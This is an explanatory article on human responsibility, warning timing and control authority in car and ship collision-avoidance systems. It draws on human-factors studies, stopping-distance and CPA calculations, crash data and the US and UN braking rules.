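# Human responsibility and warnings in semi-autonomous collision-avoidance systems

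## What the machine does, what the person does, and how much time there is

A collision-avoidance system detects a likely collision and warns, advises, brakes or steers to prevent it. In cars, the simplest kind is forward collision warning, a light, sound or vibration that comes on when the car is closing on something ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the driver has not braked, or has not braked hard enough. Many ships carry radar that tracks other vessels and sounds an alarm when one seems likely to pass too close, and engineers are testing software that also plans the turn to avoid it. These systems are semi-autonomous as long as a person stays in charge, either the driver of the car or the ship's officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation during a given period.

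The law and manufacturers' instructions generally leave that person responsible for the outcome. Whether this is fair depends on whether they have a real chance to prevent the collision. That chance depends largely on how long before impact the warning comes and how much of that time they need to respond. It also depends on their attention, since even an early warning can reach someone who stopped watching twenty minutes before.

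### Inform, warn, advise, act

A system that informs shows a person facts, such as another ship's course and speed on a radar screen, and leaves the person to judge them. A warning includes a judgement, because the software compares a number with a threshold before issuing it. Advice adds a suggested response, such as turning 20 degrees to starboard. A system that acts applies the brakes or moves the wheel or rudder itself. Someone who has only information needs time to notice it, recognise the danger, choose a response and carry it out, while a driver whose car is already braking doesn't need to do anything unless the system has made an error.

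Because the car is sometimes wrong, designers need a rule of control allocation, which settles whether the person or the machine acts at a given moment and which of them can overrule the other. Goodrich and Boer (2000), in *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, worked out such a rule for a system that keeps cars from drifting out of their lane. The system could warn or intervene, but an unwanted warning or tug at the wheel reduces the driver's comfort, attention and autonomy. They concluded that the system should act only where the expected gain in safety justifies that loss. They also worried that if the system is oversensitive, a driver trying not to set off the lane alarm may concentrate so hard on lane position that they neglect their speed. Early warnings can therefore cause problems beyond the false alarms that come with them.

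### Who watches the road

Goodrich and Boer also distinguish automation that drivers switch on to reduce their workload, such as cruise control, from automation that starts by itself in a dangerous moment. The usual vocabulary for cars makes much the same distinction. It comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association SAE International. Its six levels, numbered 0 to 5, cover only systems that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Warnings and emergency braking are excluded because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role.

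For each level, the taxonomy specifies who or what steers, controls speed, and watches for and responds to objects and events. It also specifies a fallback, meaning whoever must deal with the situation when the system fails or leaves the conditions in which it can drive.

| Arrangement | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, automatic emergency braking | Driver, apart from a moment's intervention | Driver | Driver |
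| Level 1, driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| Level 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver |
| Level 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Driver, after a takeover request |
| Level 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car |

The biggest change for the driver comes between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at every moment. According to a chart reproduced in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022), people using these features are still driving even when their feet are off the pedals. At Level 3, the car also watches the road, within set limits, and the driver must take over when the car issues a takeover request. ISO and SAE International expect a Level 3 car to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. In their example, a radar sensor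 fails, and the car issues the request, slows down and keeps driving while the driver gets ready. In their Level 1 example, by contrast, a camera stops reading the lane markings, and the steering support switches off at the same moment that a message appears on the console, so the driver has to steer immediately.

Under the taxonomy's definitions, a Level 1 or 2 feature that briefly performs badly because of the inherent limits of its design has not had a "system failure". If such a car does not recognise a stationary lorry as an obstacle, nothing has broken, so the car may issue no message or request, and the driver has to notice the lorry unprompted. The driver's duty to watch the road covers such cases. ISO and SAE International attach that duty to the role of driver, and a driver who neglects the road with cruise control engaged still has that role.

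This is also the arrangement carmakers are now selling. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and the consultancy expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Level 3 cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only on some roads, at limited speeds and in good weather. Hands-free Level 2 systems, which the trade calls "Level 2+", are spreading instead.

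### Seconds on the road

Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) has a time to collision of 3.5 seconds when it is 97 metres from a stationary lorry. The calculation assumes that neither vehicle changes speed. If the vehicle ahead brakes, the real time will be shorter.

Whether 3.5 seconds is enough depends on the stopping distance:

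stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the road that the car covers before the brakes bite, and the second is the road it covers while they work. Take an invented driver who needs 1.5 seconds to see the danger and press the pedal, in a car that then slows at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 100 km/h the response uses up 42 metres and the braking 55, for a total of 97. This driver has to start responding 3.5 seconds away from the lorry. A machine that brakes at once needs only the 55 metres, or 2.0 seconds. (No real machine is quite that fast, since sensors and software also take time to settle on what they are looking at.)

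Dividing the formula by speed gives the time to collision at which the response must begin, which is the response time plus speed ÷ (2 × deceleration). At any speed, a warning to a person must therefore come earlier than automatic braking would by the person's response time, here 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the warning must come at a time to collision of 2.5 seconds, while automatic braking can begin at 1.0 second.

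A warning quickly loses value as it is delayed. If the warning at 100 km/h comes half a second late, at 3.0 seconds, the same driver brakes as hard as before and still hits the lorry at about 49 km/h. At 2.5 seconds, the impact is at about 70 km/h. At 1.5 seconds, the car hits the lorry at full speed just as the driver's foot reaches the pedal, so the warning could not have made any difference.

A response time of 1.5 seconds also assumes that the person is already driving. Green's *Takeover Time* gives response times of up to four seconds or more for people taking back control from an automated car. With four seconds in the formula, the signal has to come 166 metres before the lorry, at a time to collision of 6.0 seconds. Designers cannot have the system warn that early in every case, because most objects 166 metres ahead will have moved, or the driver will have steered round them, by the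 time the car gets there.

### Minutes at sea

A ship at 15 knots takes four minutes to cover one nautical mile (1,852 metres). Two such ships meeting head-on close at 30 knots, or one mile every two minutes. *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, the standard from the International Maritime Organization (the United Nations shipping agency) for sets installed since July 2008, calls for radar that can track other vessels out to at least 12 miles. At that range, the two ships are 24 minutes from meeting. That is far more time than a driver has, but a ship turns slowly and stops even more slowly, so the officer of the watch can do little in the last few minutes. The officer has to act while the other vessel is still some way off and the danger is not yet obvious by eye.

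Time to collision is a poor guide here, because ships mostly approach each other at an angle, and the question is how near they will come. Navigators use two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the least distance at which two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to get there. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **w** its velocity relative to one's own, then

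TCPA = −(**r** · **w**) ÷ |**w**|², and CPA = |**r** + **w** × TCPA|.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 15 knots, and another, six miles ahead and six miles to the east, is heading west at the same speed. Both will reach the same spot in 24 minutes, so the CPA is zero and the TCPA is 24 minutes. An officer on the first ship would see the second on a constant compass bearing, north-east, which is the classic sign of a collision course. If the second ship makes only 12 knots, it passes astern of the first, and the two are closest after about 26 minutes, at 0.9 miles. The Nautical Institute's rule of thumb is a CPA of two miles in the open sea and one mile in restricted waters, so the officer would want to act in either setting.

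The radar makes this calculation for every ship it tracks. Under the International Maritime Organization's standard, it must give an alarm when both numbers fall below set limits. The standard allows it to track a target for one minute before showing a rough trend and three minutes before predicting the target's motion. Two ships closing at 30 knots cover a mile and a half in those three minutes. *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1* (2024), British guidance for watchkeepers, treats action before then as riskier. It also cautions that the display does not instantly show a change of course by the other ship, and that at close quarters the true CPA may be near zero when the screen shows something larger. The displayed CPA is therefore less reliable when the ships are close.

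### What the rules of the sea require

The duties of that officer come from the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, or COLREGs, which Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency prints in *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996* (2004). Under Rule 5, every vessel must keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and all other appropriate means. Rule 7 requires a vessel to use all available means to judge whether there is a risk of collision, to presume there is one if in doubt, and not to base assumptions on scanty radar information. When two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way, and Rule 16 requires it to take "early and substantial action". The other ship must keep its course and speed, but may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that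 the first is not taking appropriate action. Under Rule 8, any change of course or speed should, if circumstances allow, be large enough for the other ship to notice. Rule 2, headed "Responsibility", says that nothing in the rules excuses a vessel, or its owner, master or crew, from the consequences of neglecting the rules or any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen may require.

The COLREGS do not define "early" in miles or minutes, or "substantial" in degrees, as Porathe (2019) found in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* when he considered how a programmer would turn the rules into code. He still thinks the rules should stay general, because numbers could never cover every strait and traffic pattern. He reads Rule 2 as requiring mariners always to follow the rules, but also to depart from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger, so anyone who has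 had a collision has quite likely broken one of these two requirements. This flexibility leaves the officer without a figure for when it is too late to act, and a court or an investigator will decide that moment afterwards, knowing the outcome.

### The job that is left over

Keeping a lookout at sea and supervising a Level 2 car are both monitoring tasks. The standard argument about monitoring comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. The operator must therefore supervise a machine that was installed because it does the job better than the operator.

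People do this badly, and Bainbridge gave several reasons. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be inexperienced when a fault occurs. Operators about to take over a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get the feel of what it was doing, but someone who must take over at once has no time to do this. These problems arise together when something unusual is happening and the operator needs more skill than normal.

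The remedies she considered also have problems. If people cannot watch for rare events, an alarm must do it for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She was firmest about speed. Manual shutdown is usable where a process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Where failure comes within a few seconds and without warning, there must be a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The invented driver with 3.5 seconds is clearly in the second situation. A ship's officer with 24 minutes starts in the first, but gets closer to the second the longer they wait to act.

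It is less certain how far the argument applies to driving. More happens on a motorway than on a quiet control panel, and drivers do catch many of the machine's mistakes. A researcher writing in SAE International's magazine reported, from work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that drivers start the vast majority of handovers from Level 2 systems, apparently because they can see which situations the car manages poorly. But a count of handovers leaves out those that should have happened and did not. The same work also found evidence that drivers choose higher speeds with these features on. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to Bainbridge's paper and criticises the whole discipline for treating the variability of human performance as a defect to eliminate or control, although few of the discipline's own solutions would work without people adapting. Bainbridge would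 probably have agreed with much of this, since her complaint was about the job, which she thought impossible for anyone not already in active control.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Responsible" has at least four meanings here, and arguments about automation often shift between them. It can mean having the task, which is what ISO and SAE International mean by the driver's role and is settled before anything happens. It can mean having caused the outcome, usually along with several other causes, and in this sense a machine or a badly parked lorry can be responsible as well as a person. It can mean deserving blame. It can also mean being legally liable, so that a court may punish the person or make them pay.

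Having the task does not by itself make a person blameworthy. Suppose the driver was watching the road at 100 km/h when the car steered towards the lorry without any earlier sign of trouble, and the warning came 1.5 seconds before impact. The driver had the task and was among the causes, yet it is hard to say what they should have done. If they had been reading messages for the previous ten seconds, blame would be much easier to assign, though the warning would have been just as late. Bainbridge's argument complicates even this case, because if attention reliably fails in the kind of job she described as "very boring but very responsible", some of the blame for the lapse may belong to whoever designed the job.

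Under the British regulations of 1996, when a vessel breaks the COLREGs, her owner, her master and whoever was in charge of handling her at the time are each guilty of an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison on indictment. The last category covers the officer of the watch, and the owner can be guilty without having been aboard. For cars, S&P Global says that the driver remains responsible at Level 2 and that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, which it gives as one reason why makers confine Level 3 to so few roads. This is a rough summary of laws that differ between countries, and the driver's responsibility at Level 2 does not rule out a claim against the maker as well.

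## Automatic emergency braking: when to warn, when to brake, who may overrule

Bainbridge argued that the response has to be automatic when failure comes within seconds, and carmakers have largely accepted this for braking. In 2016 twenty of them promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the vehicles they sold in the United States. By the end of 2023 they had fitted it to at least 95%, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story in French. Designers still have to choose how early the system should warn, how long it can wait before braking, and how the driver may cancel the braking. These choices are hard because the software has to predict the next few seconds of traffic, and its predictions become less accurate further ahead.

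### From the sensor to the brakes

A radar, a camera or a combination of sensors first measures an object's distance and direction. Software then calculates the object's speed and acceleration from changes in these measurements. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that the measurements become less accurate with distance, so a system that looks further ahead will report more objects that are not there. The sensors also miss much of what a person uses to guess another driver's plans. For example, a camera can detect a brake light, but the light shows only that the car ahead is slowing, not how hard it is braking.

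The software then estimates the threat, most simply as a time to collision, and compares it with two thresholds. The system warns the driver when the time falls below the higher threshold and brakes when it falls below the lower one. *Key Human Factors Development Principles for DMS Enhanced Collision Avoidance System Development*, a Volvo Cars paper by Ljung Aust, Tivesten and colleagues, gives 1.7 seconds as an example of a warning threshold. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), a proposal from the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a system that can also add braking force when the driver is already braking but too gently.

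A single braking threshold cannot suit every speed. At 100 km/h, the car in the earlier example had to start braking when it was 2.0 seconds from the lorry. If it waited until it was 1.0 second away, which was enough at 50 km/h, it would hit the lorry at about 70 km/h.

Two seconds before a collision, the driver may still be able to steer around the obstacle. Jones considered a car at 60 mph (97 km/h) approaching a stopped object. Braking hard at 0.8 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, the car needs 150 feet to stop, so it must start braking 1.7 seconds away. Moving ten feet sideways at 0.5 g takes only 1.1 seconds, if there is room. The driver can therefore still steer clear for about 0.6 seconds after it is too late to stop. A car that has to avoid contact by braking alone must act before that interval begins, when an attentive driver may be about to overtake. On the same figures,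 below roughly 40 mph the last chance to steer comes before the last chance to brake, so automatic braking in town interferes much less with what a competent driver might be planning.

### The price of an early warning

Drivers who respond more slowly need earlier warnings. Jones calculates that a driver at 60 mph who takes 6 seconds to respond, because they are distracted or doubt the warning, needs it more than 7 seconds before the collision. Many warnings given that early would be unnecessary.

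Some unnecessary warnings are false alarms, triggered by something like a sensor error when there is no hazard. Others are nuisance alarms, triggered by something real that needs no action, such as a car already turning off the road. Better sensors reduce false alarms but do little about nuisance alarms, because nobody can be sure at the moment of the warning what the other car will do.

Jones draws the trade-off as a curve. For each possible threshold he plots the probability that an alert is unnecessary against the probability that the driver escapes the collision. With a very late threshold nearly every alert has a real danger behind it, but few drivers can still respond. Moving the threshold earlier raises both probabilities, and the best place to stop depends on what a missed hazard costs compared with an unnecessary alert. If only collisions counted, the designer would warn as early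 as the sensors allowed. But the curve itself shifts with experience. Drivers who have had many pointless alerts start to ignore them, or lose time checking whether this one is real, and then the early warning buys less than the calculation promised. (At sea the crew can go further and silence the alarm, as on the tanker *Hafnia Nile* in 2024.)

The rarity of real hazards makes this much worse than most people would guess. Take an invented system that meets one real hazard in every 100,000 km, detects 99% of them, and also triggers falsely once in every 10,000 km. Over 100,000 km it gives 0.99 true warnings on average and 10 false ones. The share of warnings that are true is

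0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) = 0.09, or about 9%.

The hypothetical system, which catches 99 hazards in 100, therefore gives about ten false warnings for every true one. Perfect detection would raise the share of warnings that are true only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make half the warnings true, the engineers would have to cut false warnings tenfold, to about one in 100,000 km. An American car covers about 13,500 miles a year on average, so without that cut its driver would get about two false warnings a year and a true one every four or five years.

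Ljung Aust and colleagues think a system has to be right more than half the time, because otherwise its warnings will seem random to the driver. The invented system, which is right 9% of the time, falls far short. But their argument is a little loose. An alarm that went off at random would almost never coincide with a hazard, so the invented system's alarms still carry a good deal of information. They also cite an experiment in which drivers trusted a lane-departure warning almost as much as an accurate one, even though it missed one departure in three and gave some false alarms. They leave the tolerable ratio open, and it probably depends on how serious each mistake is for the driver.

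A false warning briefly irritates the driver, but false braking can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent, because the driver behind has no reason to expect it. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, an article in the American truckers' magazine Land Line, describes an investigation, open since May 2023, into 18 complaints that Freightliner lorries braked with no obstacle ahead. Some of the lorries came to a complete stop in a lane of traffic. Drivers have also complained to regulators that the shadow of an overpass, or a guardrail on a bend, set off the brakes.

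This is why designers set a stricter threshold for braking than for warning. Suppose the car in this example brakes only on much stronger evidence, catching 90% of hazards and braking falsely once in a million kilometres. Over that distance it brakes correctly nine times and wrongly once, so 90% of its interventions are justified, but it now misses one hazard in ten instead of one in a hundred. Waiting to brake also strengthens the evidence, since a car that was going to turn off has usually done so by the time the gap is down to a second or two.

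### When to assist and when to replace the driver

Goodrich and Boer put numbers on this choice, for a car drifting out of its lane. Their variable is the time T until the car crosses the line, if the driver does not move the wheel. They give every possible action, whether a warning or a correction of the steering, a safety gain and a cost to the driver's autonomy. Leaving out constants, the two are

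gain = T × e^(−T/T₀), and cost = k × T² × F(T).

The gain rises with T up to T₀, because an earlier action leaves more time to recover, and then falls, because the action becomes less relevant to what the car is doing now. In the cost, F(T) is the probability that the predicted lane departure is false, which grows with T, and k is larger for a correction than for a warning. The car should act only when the gain exceeds b times the cost, where b reflects how much this driver minds interference. It should never take the wheel when a warning would be both safer and less intrusive.

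For warnings they set T₀, the most useful moment considering safety alone, at 4 seconds, because research found that most drivers respond to something unexpected within 1.5 to 4 seconds, with an average of 2.5. For corrections they chose 2 seconds, so that the driver would have time to react to a warning first. With typical values for the driver's preferences, the car should warn when T falls below 2.03 seconds and correct the steering when it falls below 1.01. Allowing for the driver's annoyance cuts the warning time about in half, so a surprised driver with the average response time would react too late to stay in the lane and would depend on the steering correction.

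Goodrich and Boer then repeated the calculation with a computer model of a skilled driver. At one setting of b, the warning came at 0.76 seconds and the correction at 0.61, with a 6.9% chance of falsely warning an attentive driver and a 3.7% chance of falsely correcting one. Nobody can respond to a warning in the 0.15 seconds between the two, so the warning only gives notice of the correction and no longer lets the driver act first.

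These times do not carry over to braking, which has different physics, and Goodrich and Boer did not test them on people. They also set the relative penalty for a correction by judgement. Still, their method shows that the boundary between assisting and replacing the driver depends on a preference as well as on reaction times. Under their equations, a driver who puts no weight on autonomy would get a continuous warning, but the car would not take over the steering until 1.57 seconds before the line. A driver who dislikes all interference would get no help until the last instant. A carmaker that ships only one setting makes that choice for all its customers.

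### Two-stage warnings and sounds with a direction

Splitting the warning into a mild early signal and an urgent late one can soften the trade-off. Jones tested this in a driving simulator. Drivers kept to 55–60 mph on a four-lane rural road while distracted by tasks such as map-reading, and met eight different hazards, including an oncoming car that turned across their path and a cyclist who moved into the lane. Each driver tried four arrangements in random order, with two hazards in each. One gave no alert. Another gave only a late alert, a yellow bar across the dashboard with a sound, at a time to collision of 2.4 seconds. The other two added a silent early alert at 5.4 seconds, a yellow frame that either lit up in a fixed place above the dashboard or surrounded the hazard and moved with it.

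Drivers who received the early alerts responded earlier and more consistently than those who did not, and avoided the hazards more effectively. They also said they trusted the early alerts, especially those that pointed at the hazard. According to Jones, the early signal prepares the driver, who may ease off slightly and will then respond faster if the urgent alert follows. Marking the hazard saves the driver time looking for it and shows the reason for an alert that turns out to be unnecessary.

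The simulator added some unnecessary alerts, so the drivers could not assume that every signal meant a crash. But they still met eight serious hazards in one experiment, while an ordinary driver might not meet one in years. A laboratory session cannot show whether, after six months of commuting, people would still value a light that comes on 5.4 seconds from every slowing car.

Designers have also disagreed about which direction a warning sound should come from. It could come from the side of the danger, to draw the driver's eyes there, or from the safe side, to prompt a turn that way. Chen and colleagues compared the two in *Effectiveness of Lateral Auditory Collision Warnings*, using videos of a semi-autonomous drive in which a pedestrian crossed the road. When the pedestrian set out from one side, people responded faster to a tone from that side than to a tone from the side they should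 steer towards. This advantage disappeared when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road and walked to one side. The sound seems to help by drawing attention to where the pedestrian already is, much as Jones's moving frame did, but it gives little help in choosing which way to turn.

### Warning a driver who is looking away

The same warning can come too late for one driver and be pointless for another. Ljung Aust and colleagues propose addressing this with the driver monitoring system, a camera or sensor that estimates whether the driver is paying attention.

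Drivers rarely need help from a collision-avoidance system. At the American rate of 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, a car driven the average distance would run for about 5,500 years per death. Lesser crashes are far more common, but the system may still prevent a severe one only once in a decade or a lifetime of driving. At least half of customers learn what these systems do by trial and error, so they have to learn from milder encounters. Each warning raises or lowers the driver's trust, depending on whether it made sense at the time. If a driver travelling at 50 km/h were warned 5 seconds before reaching a stationary car, when it was still nearly 70 metres away, the warning would strike most people as false.

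If the system doesn't monitor the driver, engineers assume that nobody would willingly let the time to collision fall below, say, 1.7 seconds. They add exceptions for situations such as overtaking, where the gap gets very short while the driver is in full control. Where they are unsure, they tend to suppress the warning. With a camera on the driver's face, the system can check whether the driver is looking at the hazard and warn more freely when the driver is not.

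Ljung Aust and colleagues also propose delaying the warning for a driver who is looking ahead. A driver who is looking away needs 500 to 700 milliseconds to look back at the road. If the warning comes 1.7 seconds before a projected collision, that driver first sees the danger at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, when it looks serious. An attentive driver sees it at 1.7 seconds and may find the warning unnecessary. Delaying the attentive driver's warning by 500 to 700 milliseconds means that both drivers judge the same situation and have the same time left to respond. Volvo's researchers prefer this to cancelling the warning, because some drivers look straight at a hazard without taking it in.

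The delay puts those drivers at greater risk. Suppose a driver approaches a stationary car at 50 km/h, looking at the road but not paying attention, and brakes hard one second after the warning. If the warning comes 1.7 seconds before the car would hit at its current speed, the impact is at about 27 km/h. If it comes 0.6 seconds later, the impact is at about 47 km/h. The delay is reasonable only if the car will brake automatically when the warning fails, and in that case the brakes provide the protection and the warning mainly maintains trust. The benefit to trust is also a prediction, since the paper sets out design principles and does not report a trial of delayed warnings.

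Its last principle concerns drunk, ill or very sleepy drivers. A car cannot easily diagnose these conditions, and a maker who tried would face privacy objections and need medical certification. The paper instead recommends looking for marked departures from normal driving and gaze patterns. Most people drive in much the same way after hundreds of hours of practice, so a large deviation is good evidence that something is wrong, whatever the cause. The car could then warn or brake even when the driver's hands and feet seem active, which would normally make it hold back.

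### Who has the last word

A driver needs a way to overrule the car unless the designer has given the car final authority. Muslim and Itoh of the University of Tsukuba in Japan, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared these two designs in three simulator experiments with 130 drivers. Their systems steered instead of braking, but the conflict over authority is the same. Participants drove at 80 km/h on a two-lane carriageway and pulled out to pass slower vehicles, sometimes when another vehicle was alongside or coming up fast.

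The first experiment had 48 drivers, 24 with each system. One system sounded an alert and stiffened the steering wheel, raising the resistance from 1 to as much as 9.6 newton-metres, which the driver could overcome. The other disconnected the wheel and held the car in its lane, leaving the driver only the pedals. It sounded one tone as it took over, another when the danger had passed, and a third, three seconds later, when it returned steering to the driver.

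Both systems could detect a vehicle in the blind spot, but not a car approaching from behind at 100 km/h or a car ahead that stopped suddenly just after the driver had abandoned an overtaking manoeuvre. The drivers did not know about these limits. *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) is the summary of Muslim's doctoral thesis, under a fuller form of the author's name. It breaks down the collisions, with each figure out of 48 dangerous events.

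| Collision | Stiff wheel, driver can override | Wheel disconnected, car decides |
|---|---|---|
| With a vehicle in the next lane, hazard within the system's design | 6 | 0 |
| With a vehicle in the next lane, hazard outside it | 23 | 20 |
| With the vehicle ahead, hazard within the system's design | 1 | 3 |
| With the vehicle ahead, hazard outside it | 9 | 20 |

When the system could detect the hazard, letting it override the driver's steering prevented every collision with vehicles in the next lane. When it could not, drivers whose steering was disabled hit the car ahead more than twice as often as drivers whose wheel only stiffened. They could hardly avoid that car by braking alone, but the system blocked their steering to protect them from a motorcycle beside them. They were also slower to brake than drivers with the stiff wheel. Alzamili suggests that the automatic action distracted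 them, while a stiff wheel kept drivers aware of what the car was doing. Overall, the two systems had similar numbers of collisions, with 39 and 43 in 96 events each.

The second experiment widened the area that the systems could monitor, so every hazard was now one they were designed to handle. It also added an adaptive system, which disconnected the steering wheel only when a vehicle was in the driver's blind spot and otherwise used a stiff wheel. Forty drivers in four groups of ten met four hazards each. The group without assistance had 27 collisions in 40 events. The stiff wheel reduced this to 10 and the adaptive system to 5, while the fully automatic system had none. Yet drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more than the automatic one.

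Muslim and Itoh present the adaptive system as a good balance between safety and trust. That is fair if distrust would lead owners to switch the automatic system off, but a simulator study cannot show whether it would. Judged on collisions alone, letting the car decide was clearly better, provided it could detect everything that mattered. The first experiment had shown what happens when it can't, and a driver on a real road has no reliable way to know whether the car has missed something. This is a little less of a problem with automatic braking, which normally leaves the steering connected, so a driver who sees something the sensors have missed can still turn the wheel.

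### Four weeks of practice

Drivers might get better at working with such a system over time. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2020) describes the third experiment in full. In it, 42 drivers came to the simulator once a week for four weeks. In each test session they met four hazards: a vehicle beside the front of their car, one in the blind spot, one just behind, and one approaching fast.

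| Week | Help for the driver | Crashes in 168 events | Average braking reaction | Average largest steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 77 | 1.63 s | 0.10 radians |
| 2 | Adaptive system, two-page manual | 26 | 1.01 s | 0.18 radians |
| 3 | Adaptive system, half an hour with an illustrated manual | 8 | 0.79 s | 0.05 radians |
| 4 | Adaptive system, half an hour of practical training | 0 | 0.67 s | 0.04 radians |

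In the second week, crashes fell by two thirds even though the drivers steered worse. They turned the wheel further than before, apparently because they did not understand why it had stiffened or stopped responding. The system helped least when another car was approaching fast, where crashes fell only from 21 to 16 in 42 events. The other car looked far enough away to pull out in front of, and the drivers could push through the wheel's resistance. When the other car was in the blind spot, the drivers could not overrule their own car's steering, and crashes fell from 35 to 9.

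The later improvement is harder to explain. Every driver went through the stages in the same order and no group practised without training, so the result could come from the teaching or from repetition, as Muslim and Itoh acknowledge. The drivers also met the same four kinds of hazard each week and may have learned to expect them. Because of a limit in the simulator, the study counted a time to collision below one second as a "crash", and the drivers neither saw nor felt one when it happened. There were still 21 near-misses in the last week, 18 of them with the vehicle in the blind spot, where the car steered but the driver controlled the speed.

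Trust rose between the second and third weeks and fell slightly in the fourth, when drivers said they understood the system best. Muslim and Itoh interpret this as trust settling at a more suitable level, and the drivers' ratings did converge. The second week, when 15% of the dangerous events still ended in a crash, is probably the best guide for buyers of real cars, who may read a short manual but don't then go through dozens of drives with staged emergencies.

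### Crashes on real roads

Insurance and police records give a better idea of how these systems perform with ordinary owners. Cicchino's *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2017) compared American cars that had the equipment with the same models without it. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often. With automatic braking as well, the reduction was 50%. For crashes that injured someone, the reductions were 20% and 56%. So a warning alone prevents some crashes, but much of the benefit comes when the car can brake without the driver's response.

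The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with the American government, reported a similar figure in 2025, with automatic braking associated with 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew slowly, from 46% for cars of model years 2015–2017 to 52% for those of 2021–2023. Braking systems designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists were associated with only 9% fewer crashes involving them. These studies compare cars on the road and do not assign drivers at random, so differences between owners may account for some of the effect. They are unlikely to account for most of it, because the studies agree.

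### What the rules require

The American rule is meant to address the remaining half. NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024 for cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), a new vehicle must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. It must also detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, and have forward collision warning. Amendments in November 2024 clarified the requirements for the warning's light and sound (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). NHTSA predicted that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

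Carmakers object mainly to the requirement to avoid all contact at 62 mph. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025, and argues that it is practically impossible to meet with existing technology. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, predicts that cars built to the rule will behave erratically and confuse drivers, according to Boursorama. The industry has an interest in a weaker rule, but there is some physical basis for its complaint. To stop from 62 mph, a car has to start braking nearly two seconds before it would reach the obstacle. The driver could still steer round the obstacle at that point, and braking that early will more often be unnecessary. But a car that waits until a collision is certain will hit a stationary vehicle at motorway speed. In the two Ford crashes of 2024, the cars were approaching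 stationary vehicles at such speeds, and warning and braking both failed.

NHTSA has moved closer to the carmakers' position. When it announced the rule, its deputy administrator called the technology "mature enough to require it in all new cars and light trucks". On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to delay compliance by two years, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency proposed the delay because model year 2025 cars had trouble at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA also fears that carmakers would be unable to sell cars they cannot certify. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

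NHTSA has proposed extending its automatic emergency braking deadline by two years but has not yet adopted the change. Several headlines, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, reported that the deadline had already moved. Under the current rule, large makers must comply from 1 September 2029 and small ones a year later. The proposal would move these dates to September 2031 and September 2032. It also includes a procedure to verify that a car can detect a fault in its own braking system and alert the driver, which partly addresses Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm has stopped working.

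UN Regulation 152, which European countries and Japan apply to cars and light vans, is more explicit about the order of events. When the car is closing on a vehicle too fast to be sure of stopping, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking. If the danger appears too suddenly for that, the warning may come as late as the start of braking. Even with the full 0.8 seconds, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond would still be moving a foot to the pedal when the car began to brake. A quicker driver could act first, but for others the warning mostly helps them understand why the car is braking.

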